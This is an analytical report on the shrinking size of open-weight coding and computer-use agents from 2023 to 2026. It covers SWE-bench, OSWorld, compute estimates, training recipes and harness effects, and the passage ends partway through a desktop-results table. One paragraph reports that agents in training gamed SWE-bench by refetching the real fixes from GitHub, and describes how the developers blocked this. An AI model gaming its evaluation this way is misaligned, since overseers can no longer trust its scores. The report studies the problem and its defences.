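# The falling model size needed for working coding and computer-use agents, 2023 to 2026

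## Model size, training compute and what counts as a working agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its text output can run a command, change a file or move a mouse. Coding agents repair and extend software. Computer-use agents operate a desktop or web browser through the screen, pointer and keyboard that a person would use. The most capable agents run on their makers' servers, but developers also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain. Between 2023 and 2026, the size an open-weight model needed to work as an agent fell from tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to a few billion.

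One way to track the change since 2023 is to find the smallest open-weight model that solves a given share of real tasks. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 2,294 problems from Python projects on GitHub. Claude 2, a closed model from Anthropic, fixed only 1.96% of them. The team also trained two open-weight models for the purpose, SWE-Llama 7B and 13B (7 and 13 billion parameters), and each fixed 0.70%. A year later, the 72-billion-parameter version of Lingma SWE-GPT, an open-weight software repair model, solved 28.8% of a cleaned-up set of 500 such problems, and the 7-billion version solved 18.2%, according to leaderboard entries in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026). In July 2026, the Nanbeige LLM Lab reported in *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) that a 4-billion-parameter model solved 63.6% of the same 500.

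Part of that rise reflects changes in the tools and the problem set more than in the models. In 2023, a search program picked the files a model saw, and the model had to write the whole repair at once, without opening other files or running code. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that on a subset of 300 problems, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early set-up of this kind and 28.3% with a better one. GPT-4o's best score also roughly doubled, from 16% on the full set of problems to 33.2% on the cleaned-up set. The 63.6% score is also the developers' own measurement. The evidence for the fall in size since 2024 is stronger because the models were tested on the same set of problems, though not with the same tools.

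### Parameters, tokens and the 6 × parameters × tokens rule

A dense model uses every parameter to process each token, which is a word or a fragment of one. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into blocks and uses only a few blocks for each token. Its total parameter count determines how much memory it needs, while its active count, the number used per token, determines how much computation each token needs. *Pairing Matters* (2026), which compares coding agents that run on a single data-centre chip, includes both kinds of model. Devstral Small is dense, with 24 billion parameters. GLM-4.7-Flash has 30 billion in total and about 3 billion active, while Qwen3-Coder-Next has 80 billion in total and also about 3 billion active. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) presents the model as having a small footprint, which is fair as a description of its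 speed, but running it requires memory for all 80 billion parameters.

Some developers quote a third figure, non-embedding parameters, which excludes the tables that translate tokens into numbers and back. The difference can be large for small models. The Nanbeige model has 3 billion non-embedding parameters out of 4 billion, and Google's Gemma4-E4B has 4 billion out of 8 billion. Below, "size" means total parameters unless another count is named. Memory use also depends on quantisation, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits. A 30-billion-parameter model fills about 60 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 15 at 4 bits, which is how Jain (2026) could run coding models of that size on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory in *Beyond Benchmarks*.

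Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that go into training. For an ordinary model a short formula gives it closely enough:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Estimation*, the research institute Epoch AI's guide to its database of models, explains the factor of 6. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Learning from that token requires a second pass in the opposite direction to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much compute, or another 4 FLOP per parameter. For example, a hypothetical model with 2 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens would need 6 × (2 × 10⁹) × 10¹², or 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. A model half the size trained on twice as many tokens would need the same amount. So would a mixture-of-experts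 model with 40 billion parameters, of which 2 billion are active, trained on a trillion tokens, because only the active parameters are used for a given token.

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, so *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives it for training on shorter texts. It also underestimates the arithmetic for a looped transformer, a model that sends its data through the same layers more than once. In the Nanbeige model, for example, each token passes through the layers twice, which roughly doubles the arithmetic without adding parameters.

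Model size can therefore fall without training compute falling, and vice versa. BLOOM, an open-weight model from 2022, had 176 billion parameters but trained on only about 380 billion tokens, using about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP according to Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* data. By the formula, a dense model with 4 billion parameters would use as much compute if it trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. That amount is realistic, since the Nanbeige model trained on 28 trillion. An agent may be small because its developers found a way to reach competence with less compute, or because they used the same compute to train a smaller model on more tokens.

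### From text predictor to agent

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of general text and code. This stage usually takes most of the compute. The resulting model has broad knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions or use tools.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate chosen examples. For an agent, each example is a trajectory, a full record of what the model observed, reasoned and did during one attempt. The Nanbeige LLM Lab kept a coding trajectory only if it ended in a repair that passed the tests, and it raised the share of agent data from 5.7% in the first stage of fine-tuning to 68.9% in the last. When a successful trajectory contained a bad step, the lab left the step in the model's input but did not train the model to copy it, so that the model could learn to recover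 from the mistake without learning to make it.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a test or a judge scores the attempts, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. If the tasks are so hard that a small model nearly always fails, there is little to reinforce. The Nanbeige developers found that relatively easy tasks gave steadier training and larger gains than hard ones.

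Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, called its teacher. In *SWE-MiniSandbox*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter teacher solve about 5,000 practice tasks, then fine-tuned students of 3 and 7 billion parameters on the successful trajectories. The students solved 5.2% and 7.8% of the 500 problems in the cleaned-up set. Reinforcement learning on 1,600 further tasks raised their scores to 8.6% and 12.4%. A table in *ANTE* (2026) lists the teacher at 40.2%, so most of its skill did not transfer in this experiment. Distillation also complicates estimates of training compute, because the formula applied to a student leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

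### One coding task and one desktop task

An agent needs a harness, the program that gives the model its tools, runs its actions and returns the results. A small case that OpenAI published as a well-made test item shows how the model and harness work together. A user of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`, with an error message about a variable used before it was assigned a value.

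The harness passes this report to the model and gives it access to a copy of SymPy from before the repair. The model writes a command that searches the code for `kernS`. The harness runs it and sends back the result, which names the file. The model opens the function, finds how the program can use the variable before setting it, and writes an edit. It reruns the user's example to see whether the crash is gone, perhaps runs some of the project's existing tests, and submits the edit. The search is often the hard part. In the original set of problems, the average project had about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, and the average human repair changed 33 lines.

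On a desktop the loop is similar, but the model works from screenshots. One task in OSWorld, a test of computer use, reads: "Copy the screenshot 1.png from the desktop to where my cursor is located." A set-up script has opened a document in the word processor LibreOffice Writer and moved the cursor to the ninth line. The model receives a screenshot, writes a short thought about what is on the screen, and names an action, such as a click at given coordinates on the Insert menu. The harness carries out the click and returns a new screenshot with the menu open. The model then selects the image command and the file, confirms, saves, and marks the task as finished. Recovering from a click on the wrong item takes extra turns, and the number of turns is limited. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored from 9.1% to 23.0%, depending on how many steps it had.

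### How the four benchmarks score an attempt

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems drawn from SWE-bench. Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench from about 90,000 proposed code changes, keeping those that a project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. OpenAI then had 93 developers screen 1,699 of the resulting problems for vague descriptions and unfair tests, and discarded any that at least one of three reviewers marked as seriously flawed. The agent never sees the tests that decide its score. To solve a problem, its code must pass the tests that used to fail, which show that the bug is gone, and those that already passed, which show that nothing else broke. In the SymPy case, the deciding test calls `kernS` on the input that triggered the bug and compares the result with the correct expression.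 Since the projects are public, some of this code was probably in the models' training data.

Terminal-Bench covers command-line work more broadly, including compiling programs, configuring systems and training small models. Each of its 89 tasks has an instruction, an isolated computing environment, a test suite and a reference solution (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). In the standard harness, Terminus 2, the model types keystrokes and receives what the terminal displays. A task counts as solved only if every test passes. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired 28 tasks to make version 2.1, so scores on 2.0 and 2.1 are not interchangeable.

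OSWorld-Verified is a 2025 correction of the *OSWorld* benchmark (2024). It has 369 tasks in real desktop applications. Each task has a script that checks the final state of the machine, such as whether a file exists, what the spreadsheet cells contain, or how a setting is configured, regardless of how the agent got there. The script should accept any result that satisfies the instruction. XLANG Lab puts human performance at about 72%.

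Most checks of that kind don't work on live websites, because the right answer may change overnight. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model to judge agents on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 working sites. The model lists the task's requirements, rates every screenshot for relevance, and uses the relevant ones and the list of actions to decide whether the agent succeeded. It agreed with human reviewers about 85% of the time, so small differences between agents on this benchmark deserve little weight.

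### Where to draw the line

After some months of trying to get useful work out of open-weight models, Jain distinguished four levels: the model loads and responds, it writes coherent text, its tool calls run, and the finished code passes independent checks. This report counts a model as a working agent only at the fourth level. Success at that level is a matter of degree, with no sharp change between 39% and 40%. The thresholds used below, 20%, 40% and 60%, are therefore conventions, but without fixed thresholds each developer's best result would become its own standard.

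The same score means different things on different benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, reviewers judged 196 of the 500 problems to be less than fifteen minutes' work for a developer, so an agent that solved only those would score just under 40%. On OSWorld-Verified, 60% is not far below the human score. On Online-Mind2Web, 20% means almost nothing, because a crude program by Xue and colleagues that only typed a query into Google and opened a result solved 22% of a sample of 100 tasks.

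All three lines apply to pass@1, the share of tasks an agent solves in one attempt. Some developers report pass@k, the share solved at least once in k attempts, which can be far higher. An agent with a one-in-five chance of solving each task on every independent attempt would have a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@5 of 67%. Averaging several separate runs makes pass@1 more precise, but this report does not count scores that come from picking the best run or adding extra search during the attempt. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) reports a 4-billion-parameter agent at 38.9% on SWE-bench Verified, and at 40.7% with guided search, so under this rule the agent has not reached 40%. A margin this small is weak evidence in any case, because the standard error of a score near 40% is about 2 points with 500 tasks and about 5 with Terminal-Bench's 89.

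The harness also affects the score. To compare models on equal terms, the official SWE-bench site runs each one in the same simple loop with only a command line. Even so, the site warns that results from the first and second major versions of its harness may not be comparable.

### Three hypotheses about the floor

The competence floor is the smallest model size or the least training compute at which an agent reaches a given score on a given test. The size floor has clearly fallen, but it is unclear what has happened to the compute floor. There are three main possibilities.

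The training compute needed for a working agent may be fixed, even as models shrink. If scoring 40% on SWE-bench Verified always takes around 10²³ FLOP, each halving of the active parameters requires doubling the training tokens, and a model trained with a tenth of that compute should fall short of 40% however good its data. One well-documented model that reached 40% with 10²² FLOP would disprove this hypothesis.

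The compute needed to reach a given score may fall steadily, as better data, better teacher models and better designs produce more skill per operation. In that case it should drop by a similar factor every year, and the least compute needed to score 60% in one year should be about the same as the least needed to score 40% some time earlier.

The compute needed for a working agent may instead fall and then level off, because any method has to fit some minimum of knowledge and reasoning into the model. In the early years, this would look the same as a steady fall. Later, the yearly improvement would shrink, and the models that set records for low compute would cluster around the same level even though developers kept trying to go lower.

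A compute cap is a legal limit on the training compute a model may use. Proposals for one rest on the idea that dangerous competence takes a great deal of compute to produce. A cap would keep working if the minimum compute needed stayed the same, but if that minimum kept falling, the same cap would prevent less each year until the minimum levelled off or dropped below the cap.

The hypotheses are hard to tell apart. The smallest successful model on record sets only an upper limit on the floor, because people may not have tried anything smaller. The estimates are also rough. Epoch AI allows an error of a factor of three either way for its best-documented models and of ten for the next grade, which could hide a yearly halving between any two of them. A defender of the fixed floor can also argue that a distilled student's total should include its teacher's compute. This argument has some merit,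 but one teacher can serve any number of students, and the teacher's compute per student falls with each one.

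## Released coding agents: the smallest models at each score

By their developers' own measurements, open-weight models with about 4 billion parameters have passed all three thresholds on SWE-bench Verified (20%, 40% and 60%). In autumn 2024, one of the first open-weight models to pass 20% had 72 billion. Almost every score reported as model size fell came from the model's own developers, so the table below needs to be read with attention to who ran each test and in which harness.

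### From SWE-Llama to a 4-billion-parameter agent

The earliest models in the record, the two SWE-Llama models of October 2023, scored near zero. The 13-billion-parameter version did no better than the 7-billion version, so small size was probably not the main reason for their low scores.

A year later, Alibaba's Lingma SWE-GPT followed a fixed routine of surveying the project, locating the fault and writing the repair. The 72-billion-parameter version scored well above 20%, while the 7-billion version scored 18.2%. In December 2024 Pan and colleagues published SWE-Gym, a collection of practice tasks with working test environments, and used it to train a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 20.6%. Their headline figure of 32% relied on choosing among several attempts, so it does not count here.

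Progress was quick in 2025. That spring, SWE-agent-LM-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, reached 40.2% after training on tasks from SWE-smith, which creates them by planting bugs in working code. Mistral AI's Devstral Small reached 46.8% in May with 24 billion parameters. In August, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model with 21 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion are active, and reported a score of 60.7%. In September, the 4-billion-parameter model in *mini-coder* (Olmedo, 2025) reached 26.8% through distillation.

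The Qwen Team at Alibaba released small versions of Qwen3.5 early in 2026. The best evidence of how they perform as coding agents is a model card from a competitor, Nanbeige, which lists Qwen3.5-9B at 53.1% and Qwen3.5-4B at 38.8%. Qwen3.5-4B just missed the second line, as did the 4-billion-parameter SWE-TRACE agent, at 38.9%. Nanbeige has little reason to overstate a rival's scores, so the two Qwen figures are more likely to be too low than too high. The same card lists Nanbeige's own Nanbeige4.2-3B, released in July, at 63.6%.

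| Date | Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Score | Smallest yet past | Harness | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | Lingma SWE-GPT 72B | 72 | 72 | 28.8% | 20% | Its own routine | Developer |
| December 2024 | SWE-Gym 32B | 32 | 32 | 20.6% | 20% | OpenHands | Developers |
| Spring 2025 | SWE-agent-LM-32B | 32 | 32 | 40.2% | 40% | SWE-agent | Developers |
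| May 2025 | Devstral Small | 24 | 24 | 46.8% | 20%, 40% | OpenHands | Developer |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | 21 | 3.6 | 60.7% | 20%, 40%, 60% | OpenAI's own | Developer |
| September 2025 | mini-coder-4b | 4 | 4 | 26.8% | 20% | Command line only | Olmedo |
| Early 2026 | Qwen3.5-9B | 10 | 10 | 53.1% | 40% | OpenHands | Nanbeige, July 2026 |
| July 2026 | Nanbeige4.2-3B | 4 | 4 | 63.6% | 40%, 60% | OpenHands | Developer |

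The dates in the table are uncertain. SWE-Gym, SWE-agent-LM-32B and gpt-oss-20b each passed a threshold by less than one percentage point, so a second run could easily have put them below it. Research groups also publish many fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and one of them may well have passed 20% or 40% some months earlier than the table shows. The first entry for 60% is gpt-oss-20b because the open-weight models that had passed 60% earlier were much larger.

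If the scores are taken at face value, the model size needed for 40% fell from 32 billion parameters to 4 billion in about fifteen months, and the size needed for 60% fell from 21 billion to 4 billion in eleven months. Both sizes halved roughly every five months. These rates are based on very few models, and the last one is Nanbeige4.2-3B in both cases. If it turned out to be much weaker than advertised, the size needed would be about 10 billion parameters for 40% and 21 billion for 60%.

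The smallest model in the table to pass 20% has been mini-coder-4b since September 2025, while the records at the two higher scores have fallen to about the same size. This could mean that about 4 billion parameters is the minimum needed, or that developers have had little interest in going smaller. They tend to start from available base models, and 4 billion is a common size. The 1.7-billion-parameter model that Olmedo trained alongside mini-coder-4b scored 18.6%, which is within one standard error of 20% on a test of 500 problems, so a determined developer could probably pass 20% with a model smaller than mini-coder-4b.

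Size is also a poor guide to a particular model's score. In the Nanbeige comparison, Google's Gemma4-12B scored 44.2%, well below the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, and Gemma4-E4B, with 8 billion parameters in total, scored 14.0%. The Decoder's *Transformer co-creator Vaswani unveils high-performance Rnj-1 coding model* reports a similar spread among 8-billion-parameter models. Essential AI's Rnj-1 scored 20.8%, against 4.5% for Qwen3 8B with its reasoning switched off. Essential AI credits better pre-training more than reinforcement learning, whereas mini-coder passed 20% after being trained to imitate a larger model.

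### Rising scores between 24 and 32 billion parameters

The same progress also shows in the rising scores of models of roughly the same size. Models of 24 to 32 billion parameters suit this comparison because several developers have released one every few months and the quantised versions fit on a good laptop.

| Date | Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Reported score |
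|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | SWE-Gym 32B | 32 | 32 | 20.6% |
| Spring 2025 | SWE-agent-LM-32B | 32 | 32 | 40.2% |
| May 2025 | Devstral Small | 24 | 24 | 46.8% |
| December 2025 | Devstral Small 2 | 24 | 24 | 68.0% |
| Early 2026 | Qwen3.5-27B | 27 | 27 | 72.4% |
| 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | 27 | 77.8% |
| November 2026 | Inkling 2 Mini | 26 | 3 | 79.2% |

This series is more robust than the record of smallest models, because the rise remains when any one row is removed. It also includes a comparison between two models of the same size from one company. Mistral AI's second Devstral Small scored 21 points higher than the first, which was released seven months earlier and also has 24 billion parameters.

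Scores rose by 47 points in the year to December 2025, but by only 11 in the next eleven months. The share of unsolved tasks, a fairer measure near the top of a scale, fell from 79% to 32% in the first period and from 32% to 21% in the second, so the slowdown is not only due to there being fewer points left to gain. It may still reflect the limits of the benchmark more than those of the models. In the Qwen Team's tests, Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's strongest closed models of 2025, scored between 77.8% and 79.0% depending on the harness (*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*). Developers now report the same scores for small open-weight models, so the benchmark has little room left to separate models at this level. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports 48.2% for the new model on DeepSWE v1.1, a different coding benchmark with much more room for improvement,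 and claims the lead among open-weight models below 100 billion parameters.

Models of similar size can differ in training compute. A 27-billion-parameter model from 2026 may have trained on several times as many tokens as a 32-billion-parameter model from 2024. The SWE-Gym and SWE-smith teams also fine-tuned existing models, while the Qwen Team trained its own from the start. The series shows that size was not what limited 32-billion-parameter models in 2024, but we can't tell from these scores whether they needed more compute or better use of it.

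### How Nanbeige4.2-3B learned to repair software

Nanbeige4.2-3B is the most important case here, and its developer, the Nanbeige LLM Lab at the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, has described the training in some detail. In pre-training, the lab gave extra weight to mathematics, code and synthetic questions with answers, and mixed in a small amount of agent trajectories. The rest of the agent training came after pre-training.

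According to *Nanbeige4.2-3B*, the lab first made practice tasks from the history of real software projects. It starts from a change that a project's developers made and rebuilds the project as it stood just before. It puts that version in a sealed container with everything needed to run it, writes a task description, and hides the original repair and the tests that will grade the attempt. An automatic check confirms that the grading tests distinguish the old code from the repaired code, as in SWE-bench. The lab also looks for mismatches between the description, the tests and the repair. It rewrites tasks that can be saved and discards those that are broken, vague or give different results from run to run.

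The lab chooses which projects to mine for tasks based on its model's weaknesses. It runs the model on a small set of tasks, sorts the failures by type, and searches for projects and past repairs that exercise the same weak points. It uses later failures to guide further searches, so the tasks change as the model does. This probably matters more for a small model than a large one, because a small model likely has less capacity to spare for skills it already has.

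The lab then generates trajectories by running several harnesses on each task in parallel, including Claude Code, OpenHands, SWE-agent and programs based on OpenAI's Codex. These differ in their instructions, their editing tools and how they shorten a long history, so they lead to different routes to a repair. Training on all of them should discourage the model from learning the habits of one set of tools. The lab discards every trajectory whose repair fails the tests, then screens the individual turns in the rest for faulty tool calls, endless loops and redundant actions. It tries to keep the steps in which an agent notices a mistake and recovers.

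The lab does not name the teacher models that produced the coding trajectories. This seriously limits any estimate of what the agent cost to make, including the cost of those models.

Supervised fine-tuning then runs in three stages, each with longer texts and more agent work than the one before. The percentages below are shares of the tokens that the model learns to produce.

| Stage (longest text, in tokens) | Science, mathematics and engineering reasoning | General instructions | Agent trajectories |
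|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | 82.7% | 11.6% | 5.7% |
| 128,000 | 47.8% | 22.7% | 29.5% |
| 256,000 | 22.4% | 8.7% | 68.9% |

The lab chose this order on the assumption that an agent needs to reason before it can use tools. The assumption is reasonable, but the lab gives no result for the same data in a different order. To keep the model from copying bad turns, the lab marks each turn 1 or 0, using a written list of criteria and the results of running the code, and trains only on turns marked 1. If a wrong edit and a failed test come before a correct edit, the lab trains the model only on the correct edit and keeps the first two steps as context.

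After fine-tuning, the model still repeated itself, looped while reasoning, and sometimes failed to stop. The lab treated these problems with reinforcement learning against a reward model, a separate model trained to grade responses for correctness, format and a proper ending. On PinchBench-V2, a test of everyday assistant tasks, accuracy rose from 55.9% to 75.5% while the average output shrank from about 20,500 tokens to 11,800. The lab argues that small agents often fail because of loops and malformed output rather than bad reasoning, so removing these problems reveals ability the model already had. Its figures support this only in part. The share of PinchBench attempts with formatting errors or excessive length fell from 5.4% to 2.7%, which is too small a change to account for a gain of nearly 20 points. The explanation fits better on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, where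 such failures fell from 17% to 2% and accuracy rose by 7 points.

A further round of reinforcement learning taught the model to reason at less length. For each practice problem, the lab took the median length of earlier correct answers as a budget, and then subtracted a penalty from the reward of any answer that ran over:

reward = task reward − α × p × (length − budget) / (maximum length − budget)

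The fraction is held between 0 and 1, so an answer within budget loses nothing. The constant α sets the largest possible penalty, and p is the share of current attempts at the problem that are fully correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the budget is 8,000 tokens, the maximum is 32,000 and α is 0.5. An answer of 20,000 tokens is halfway between budget and maximum. If 90% of attempts succeed, the answer loses 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.23. If only 10% succeed, it loses 0.025. The penalty for long reasoning is therefore close to zero on problems the model rarely solves and grows as its success rate rises. With right-or-wrong scoring and α below 1, a correct answer of any length always scores higher than an incorrect one. Training also alternated between periods with and without the penalty, to keep the model exploring.

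The last stage trained the model directly on agent tasks, using two kinds of reward. An outcome reward depends on whether the attempt succeeded. From that alone, a model that fails after eighty turns learns little about which turn caused the failure. The lab therefore added process rewards, which score individual turns on whether the tool call was correct and whether its result brought the task closer to completion. Over this stage, the rate of faulty actions fell by about 20%, and the score on a held-out set of tool-use tasks rose from 66.0 to a peak of 71.0. The improvement is useful but modest, and using the peak of a fluctuating curve slightly overstates it. Judging by these figures, the model had most of its ability as an agent before this stage began.

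The Qwen Team used a similar recipe to train Qwen3-Coder-Next. It turned past changes on GitHub into practice tasks and also planted bugs in existing projects. The planted bugs alone gave about 800,000 tasks in more than nine programming languages. The team produced trajectories with six harnesses and used Qwen3-Coder-480B, a 480-billion-parameter model, as the teacher. It then trained separate specialists for web development, tool formats, single questions and software repair, and distilled the four into one model. Both recipes use large numbers of executable tasks, several harnesses and strict filtering by test results, which suggests that these are what changed between 2024 and 2026. SWE-Gym applied the same idea at the end of 2024, on a much smaller scale.

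### Total and active parameters tell different stories

Qwen3-Coder-Next scores about 71% with 80 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active. Devstral Small 2 scores 68% with 24 billion, all of them active. At 4 bits per parameter, the Qwen model's parameters take up about 40 gigabytes of memory and the Devstral model's about 12, but the Qwen model does about an eighth as much arithmetic per token. The Devstral model is therefore the smaller one for someone with an ordinary laptop, where memory is the limit, while the Qwen model is smaller for someone paying for computation on a large server.

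The smallest model to score above 60% shrank fivefold in total parameters between August 2025 and July 2026, from the 21 billion of gpt-oss-20b to the 4 billion of Nanbeige4.2-3B. The smallest active parameter count fell much less, from 3.6 billion per token in gpt-oss-20b to 3 billion in Qwen3-Coder-Next. Nanbeige4.2-3B uses all 4 billion of its parameters for each token and sends each token through its layers twice, so it probably does more arithmetic per token than gpt-oss-20b.

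The drop in total size from 21 billion to 4 billion parameters saves a great deal of memory but does not necessarily reduce training compute, so every row of the first table is consistent with a fixed floor on training compute.

Comparing models by active parameters alone can also mislead. Olmedo lists Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an earlier model with about 3 billion active parameters, at 33.2% in a harness that offers only a command line. The Qwen Team got 71.1% from Qwen3-Coder-Next in mini-SWE-agent, a similarly simple harness. The score more than doubled while active parameters stayed about the same, but total parameters rose from 30 to 80 billion. The additional 50 billion give the model more room for knowledge, even though it uses only a small part of them for any one token. Some of the gain surely came from better training, but the two scores are not enough to determine how much came from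 the added parameters.

Inkling 2 Mini is even harder to measure by parameter count because it runs some of its layers three times, and so behaves like a model with more parameters than it stores. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) describes it as having about 26 billion "physical", or stored, parameters, with 3 billion active per token. For models like this and Nanbeige4.2-3B, calculating the arithmetic per token from either count also requires knowing how often each layer runs.

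### What a developer's own score leaves open

Each developer chooses the harness for the scores it announces, and that choice can change a score as much as a year of progress does. The Qwen Team ran the same models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.0% in one and 68.4% in another, while DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, ranged from 67.2% to 72.6%. Qwen3-Coder-Next's scores varied by less than a point. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repair problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 46.0% in one harness and 32.4% in another.

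Part of the problem is formatting. Each harness expects tool calls in a particular format, and a model that gets the format wrong fails even if its idea is good. The Qwen Team tested only whether models could follow these formats in five popular coding harnesses. GLM-4.7, an open-weight model with 358 billion parameters, scored 100% in one and 0% in another.

This doubt applies most to the entry for gpt-oss-20b. Olmedo puts the larger gpt-oss-120b at 26.0% in the harness with only a command line, slightly below his own 4-billion-parameter model. OpenAI's 60.7% for gpt-oss-20b may be accurate for OpenAI's tools and settings, but it is a poor guide to what someone else would get. Without that entry, the first model in the table's size range to pass 60% would be Devstral Small 2, four months later.

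Models also tend to score better in a harness they were trained on. In one experiment, the Qwen Team trained on growing amounts of trajectories from a single harness. Scores in that harness rose steadily, but the gains transferred only weakly to others. OpenHands trajectories helped little in SWE-agent, while SWE-agent trajectories helped moderately in OpenHands. Nanbeige4.2-3B was trained partly on OpenHands trajectories and scored its 63.6% in OpenHands, and the models it was compared with may have trained less on that harness. This is unlikely to explain its whole lead, though. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 the lab used Terminus 2, which it doesn't name as a source of coding trajectories, and its model still beat Qwen3.5-9B by 44.1% to 29.2%.

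Developers also set different limits on each attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, the lab allowed 250 turns and four hours per problem, and averaged eight separate runs, which is good practice. The Qwen Team allowed 300 turns. Such limits favour models that reason at length, and there is no agreed standard. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, thought small gaps were hard to interpret in the comparison for an earlier Inkling release, because some of the scores came from outside reports and one came from the developer's internal harness.

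A few of the gaps are puzzling because they are too large to dismiss this way. By the two developers' figures, Nanbeige4.2-3B trails Qwen3-Coder-Next by almost 8 points on SWE-bench Verified, with both in OpenHands, but leads by 46.9% to 42.7% on SWE-bench Pro, with both in SWE-agent. That would put a 4-billion-parameter model within half a point of the Qwen Team's SWE-bench Pro result for Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion parameters. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 it would be nearly 5 points above DeepSeek-V3.2. Intensive post-training may have closed the gap on these kinds of task, but the Nanbeige lab allowed ten hours for each SWE-bench Pro problem, and the scores being compared come from two labs. Neither lab has explained why a small model would beat far larger ones on the harder repair test but lose on the easier one. Independent tests should carry more weight here than more precise figures from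 either developer.

Agents can also look up the answer to a SWE-bench problem instead of working it out, because the problems come from public projects whose real repairs are on GitHub. The Qwen Team removed the obvious traces of later changes, but during reinforcement learning its agents discovered that they could reconnect the local copy of a project to GitHub, or download it again, and read the repair there. The team then blocked any command that combined the address of a code repository with a tool for fetching files, and checked trajectories by hand. For the published comparison, it removed links to the online project, along with branches and tags, from every test environment. The settings that the Nanbeige lab lists for its own SWE-bench runs include no such precaution, so readers cannot rule out that its model looked up repairs, though the omission is not evidence that it did.

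Even with perfect measurement, the cause of an improvement would be unclear because a new release changes many things at once. Nanbeige4.2-3B beats Qwen3.5-4B by 25 points on SWE-bench Verified, but the post-training described above may not explain the whole gap, because the two base models were already far apart. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, *Nanbeige4.2-3B* reports 63.8% for its base model and 51.8% for the base version of Qwen3.5-4B. The lab's own previous base model of the same size scored 47.6%. Since that model, the lab had enlarged and cleaned the pre-training data, changed the mixture, and begun sending data through the layers twice. It published no coding score for the same post-training on an ordinary base model, so the 25 points could come mostly from the post-training tasks and trajectories, mostly from the 28 trillion tokens of pre-training data, or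 from the second pass through the layers.

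## Released computer-use agents: the smallest models at each score

By mid-2026, the developer of an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters reported that it could complete 57% of the tasks on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark that uses live websites. On OSWorld-Verified, the desktop benchmark, the smallest models with official scores above 40% have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the smallest above 60% has 35 billion. The model size needed for computer use has fallen, as it has for coding, but by less at the higher scores. The desktop evidence is better than the coding evidence in one respect, because the benchmark's maintainers run the official tests themselves.

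### Early models that needed a planner

At every step, a computer-use agent has to decide what to do and then find where on the screen to do it. Researchers call the second skill grounding. In a grounding test, the model gets a screenshot and an instruction such as "open the Insert menu" and returns the coordinates of a point. The answer is correct if the point falls inside the target.

The first screen-reading models mostly improved grounding, the ability to find where to click. CogAgent, from 2023, had 18 billion parameters, and the smaller SeeClick and OS-Atlas followed in 2024. Their developers tested them mainly on recorded screens, one step at a time, so a high score did not mean that a model could finish a task. *Ferret-UI Lite* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 4-billion-parameter OS-Atlas got 80.6% of steps right on Android Control, a set of recorded phone sessions,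 when the instruction spelled out the step, but 67.5% when it was given only the overall goal. To attempt whole desktop tasks, the OS-Atlas team used GPT-4o to plan and OS-Atlas to find where to click.

Pairs of this kind show how much planning and clicking each contribute to the score. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results up to 7 August 2026, includes Jedi-7B, a 7-billion-parameter grounding model, with two planners. It completed 29.3% of tasks with GPT-4o and 51.0% with OpenAI's stronger o3. Without Jedi-7B, o3 completed 23.0%. All three had 100 steps per task. Jedi-7B's help with clicking more than doubled o3's score, and replacing GPT-4o with o3 raised the pair's score by about 22 points. These pairs are not small agents, because a large model makes the decisions.

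### Desktop tasks

Later models did both jobs themselves. ByteDance's UI-TARS came in 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions, and a group led by the University of Hong Kong and the Chinese company Moonshot AI built the OpenCUA models. The table shows the main small models and a few larger ones for comparison. Every score is from the official leaderboard except Ferret-UI Lite's, which Apple measured.

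| Date of test | Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Steps allowed | Score | Smallest yet past |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7 | 7 | 100 | 27.4% | 20% |
| July 2025 | UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 72 | 72 | 100 | 27.1% | |
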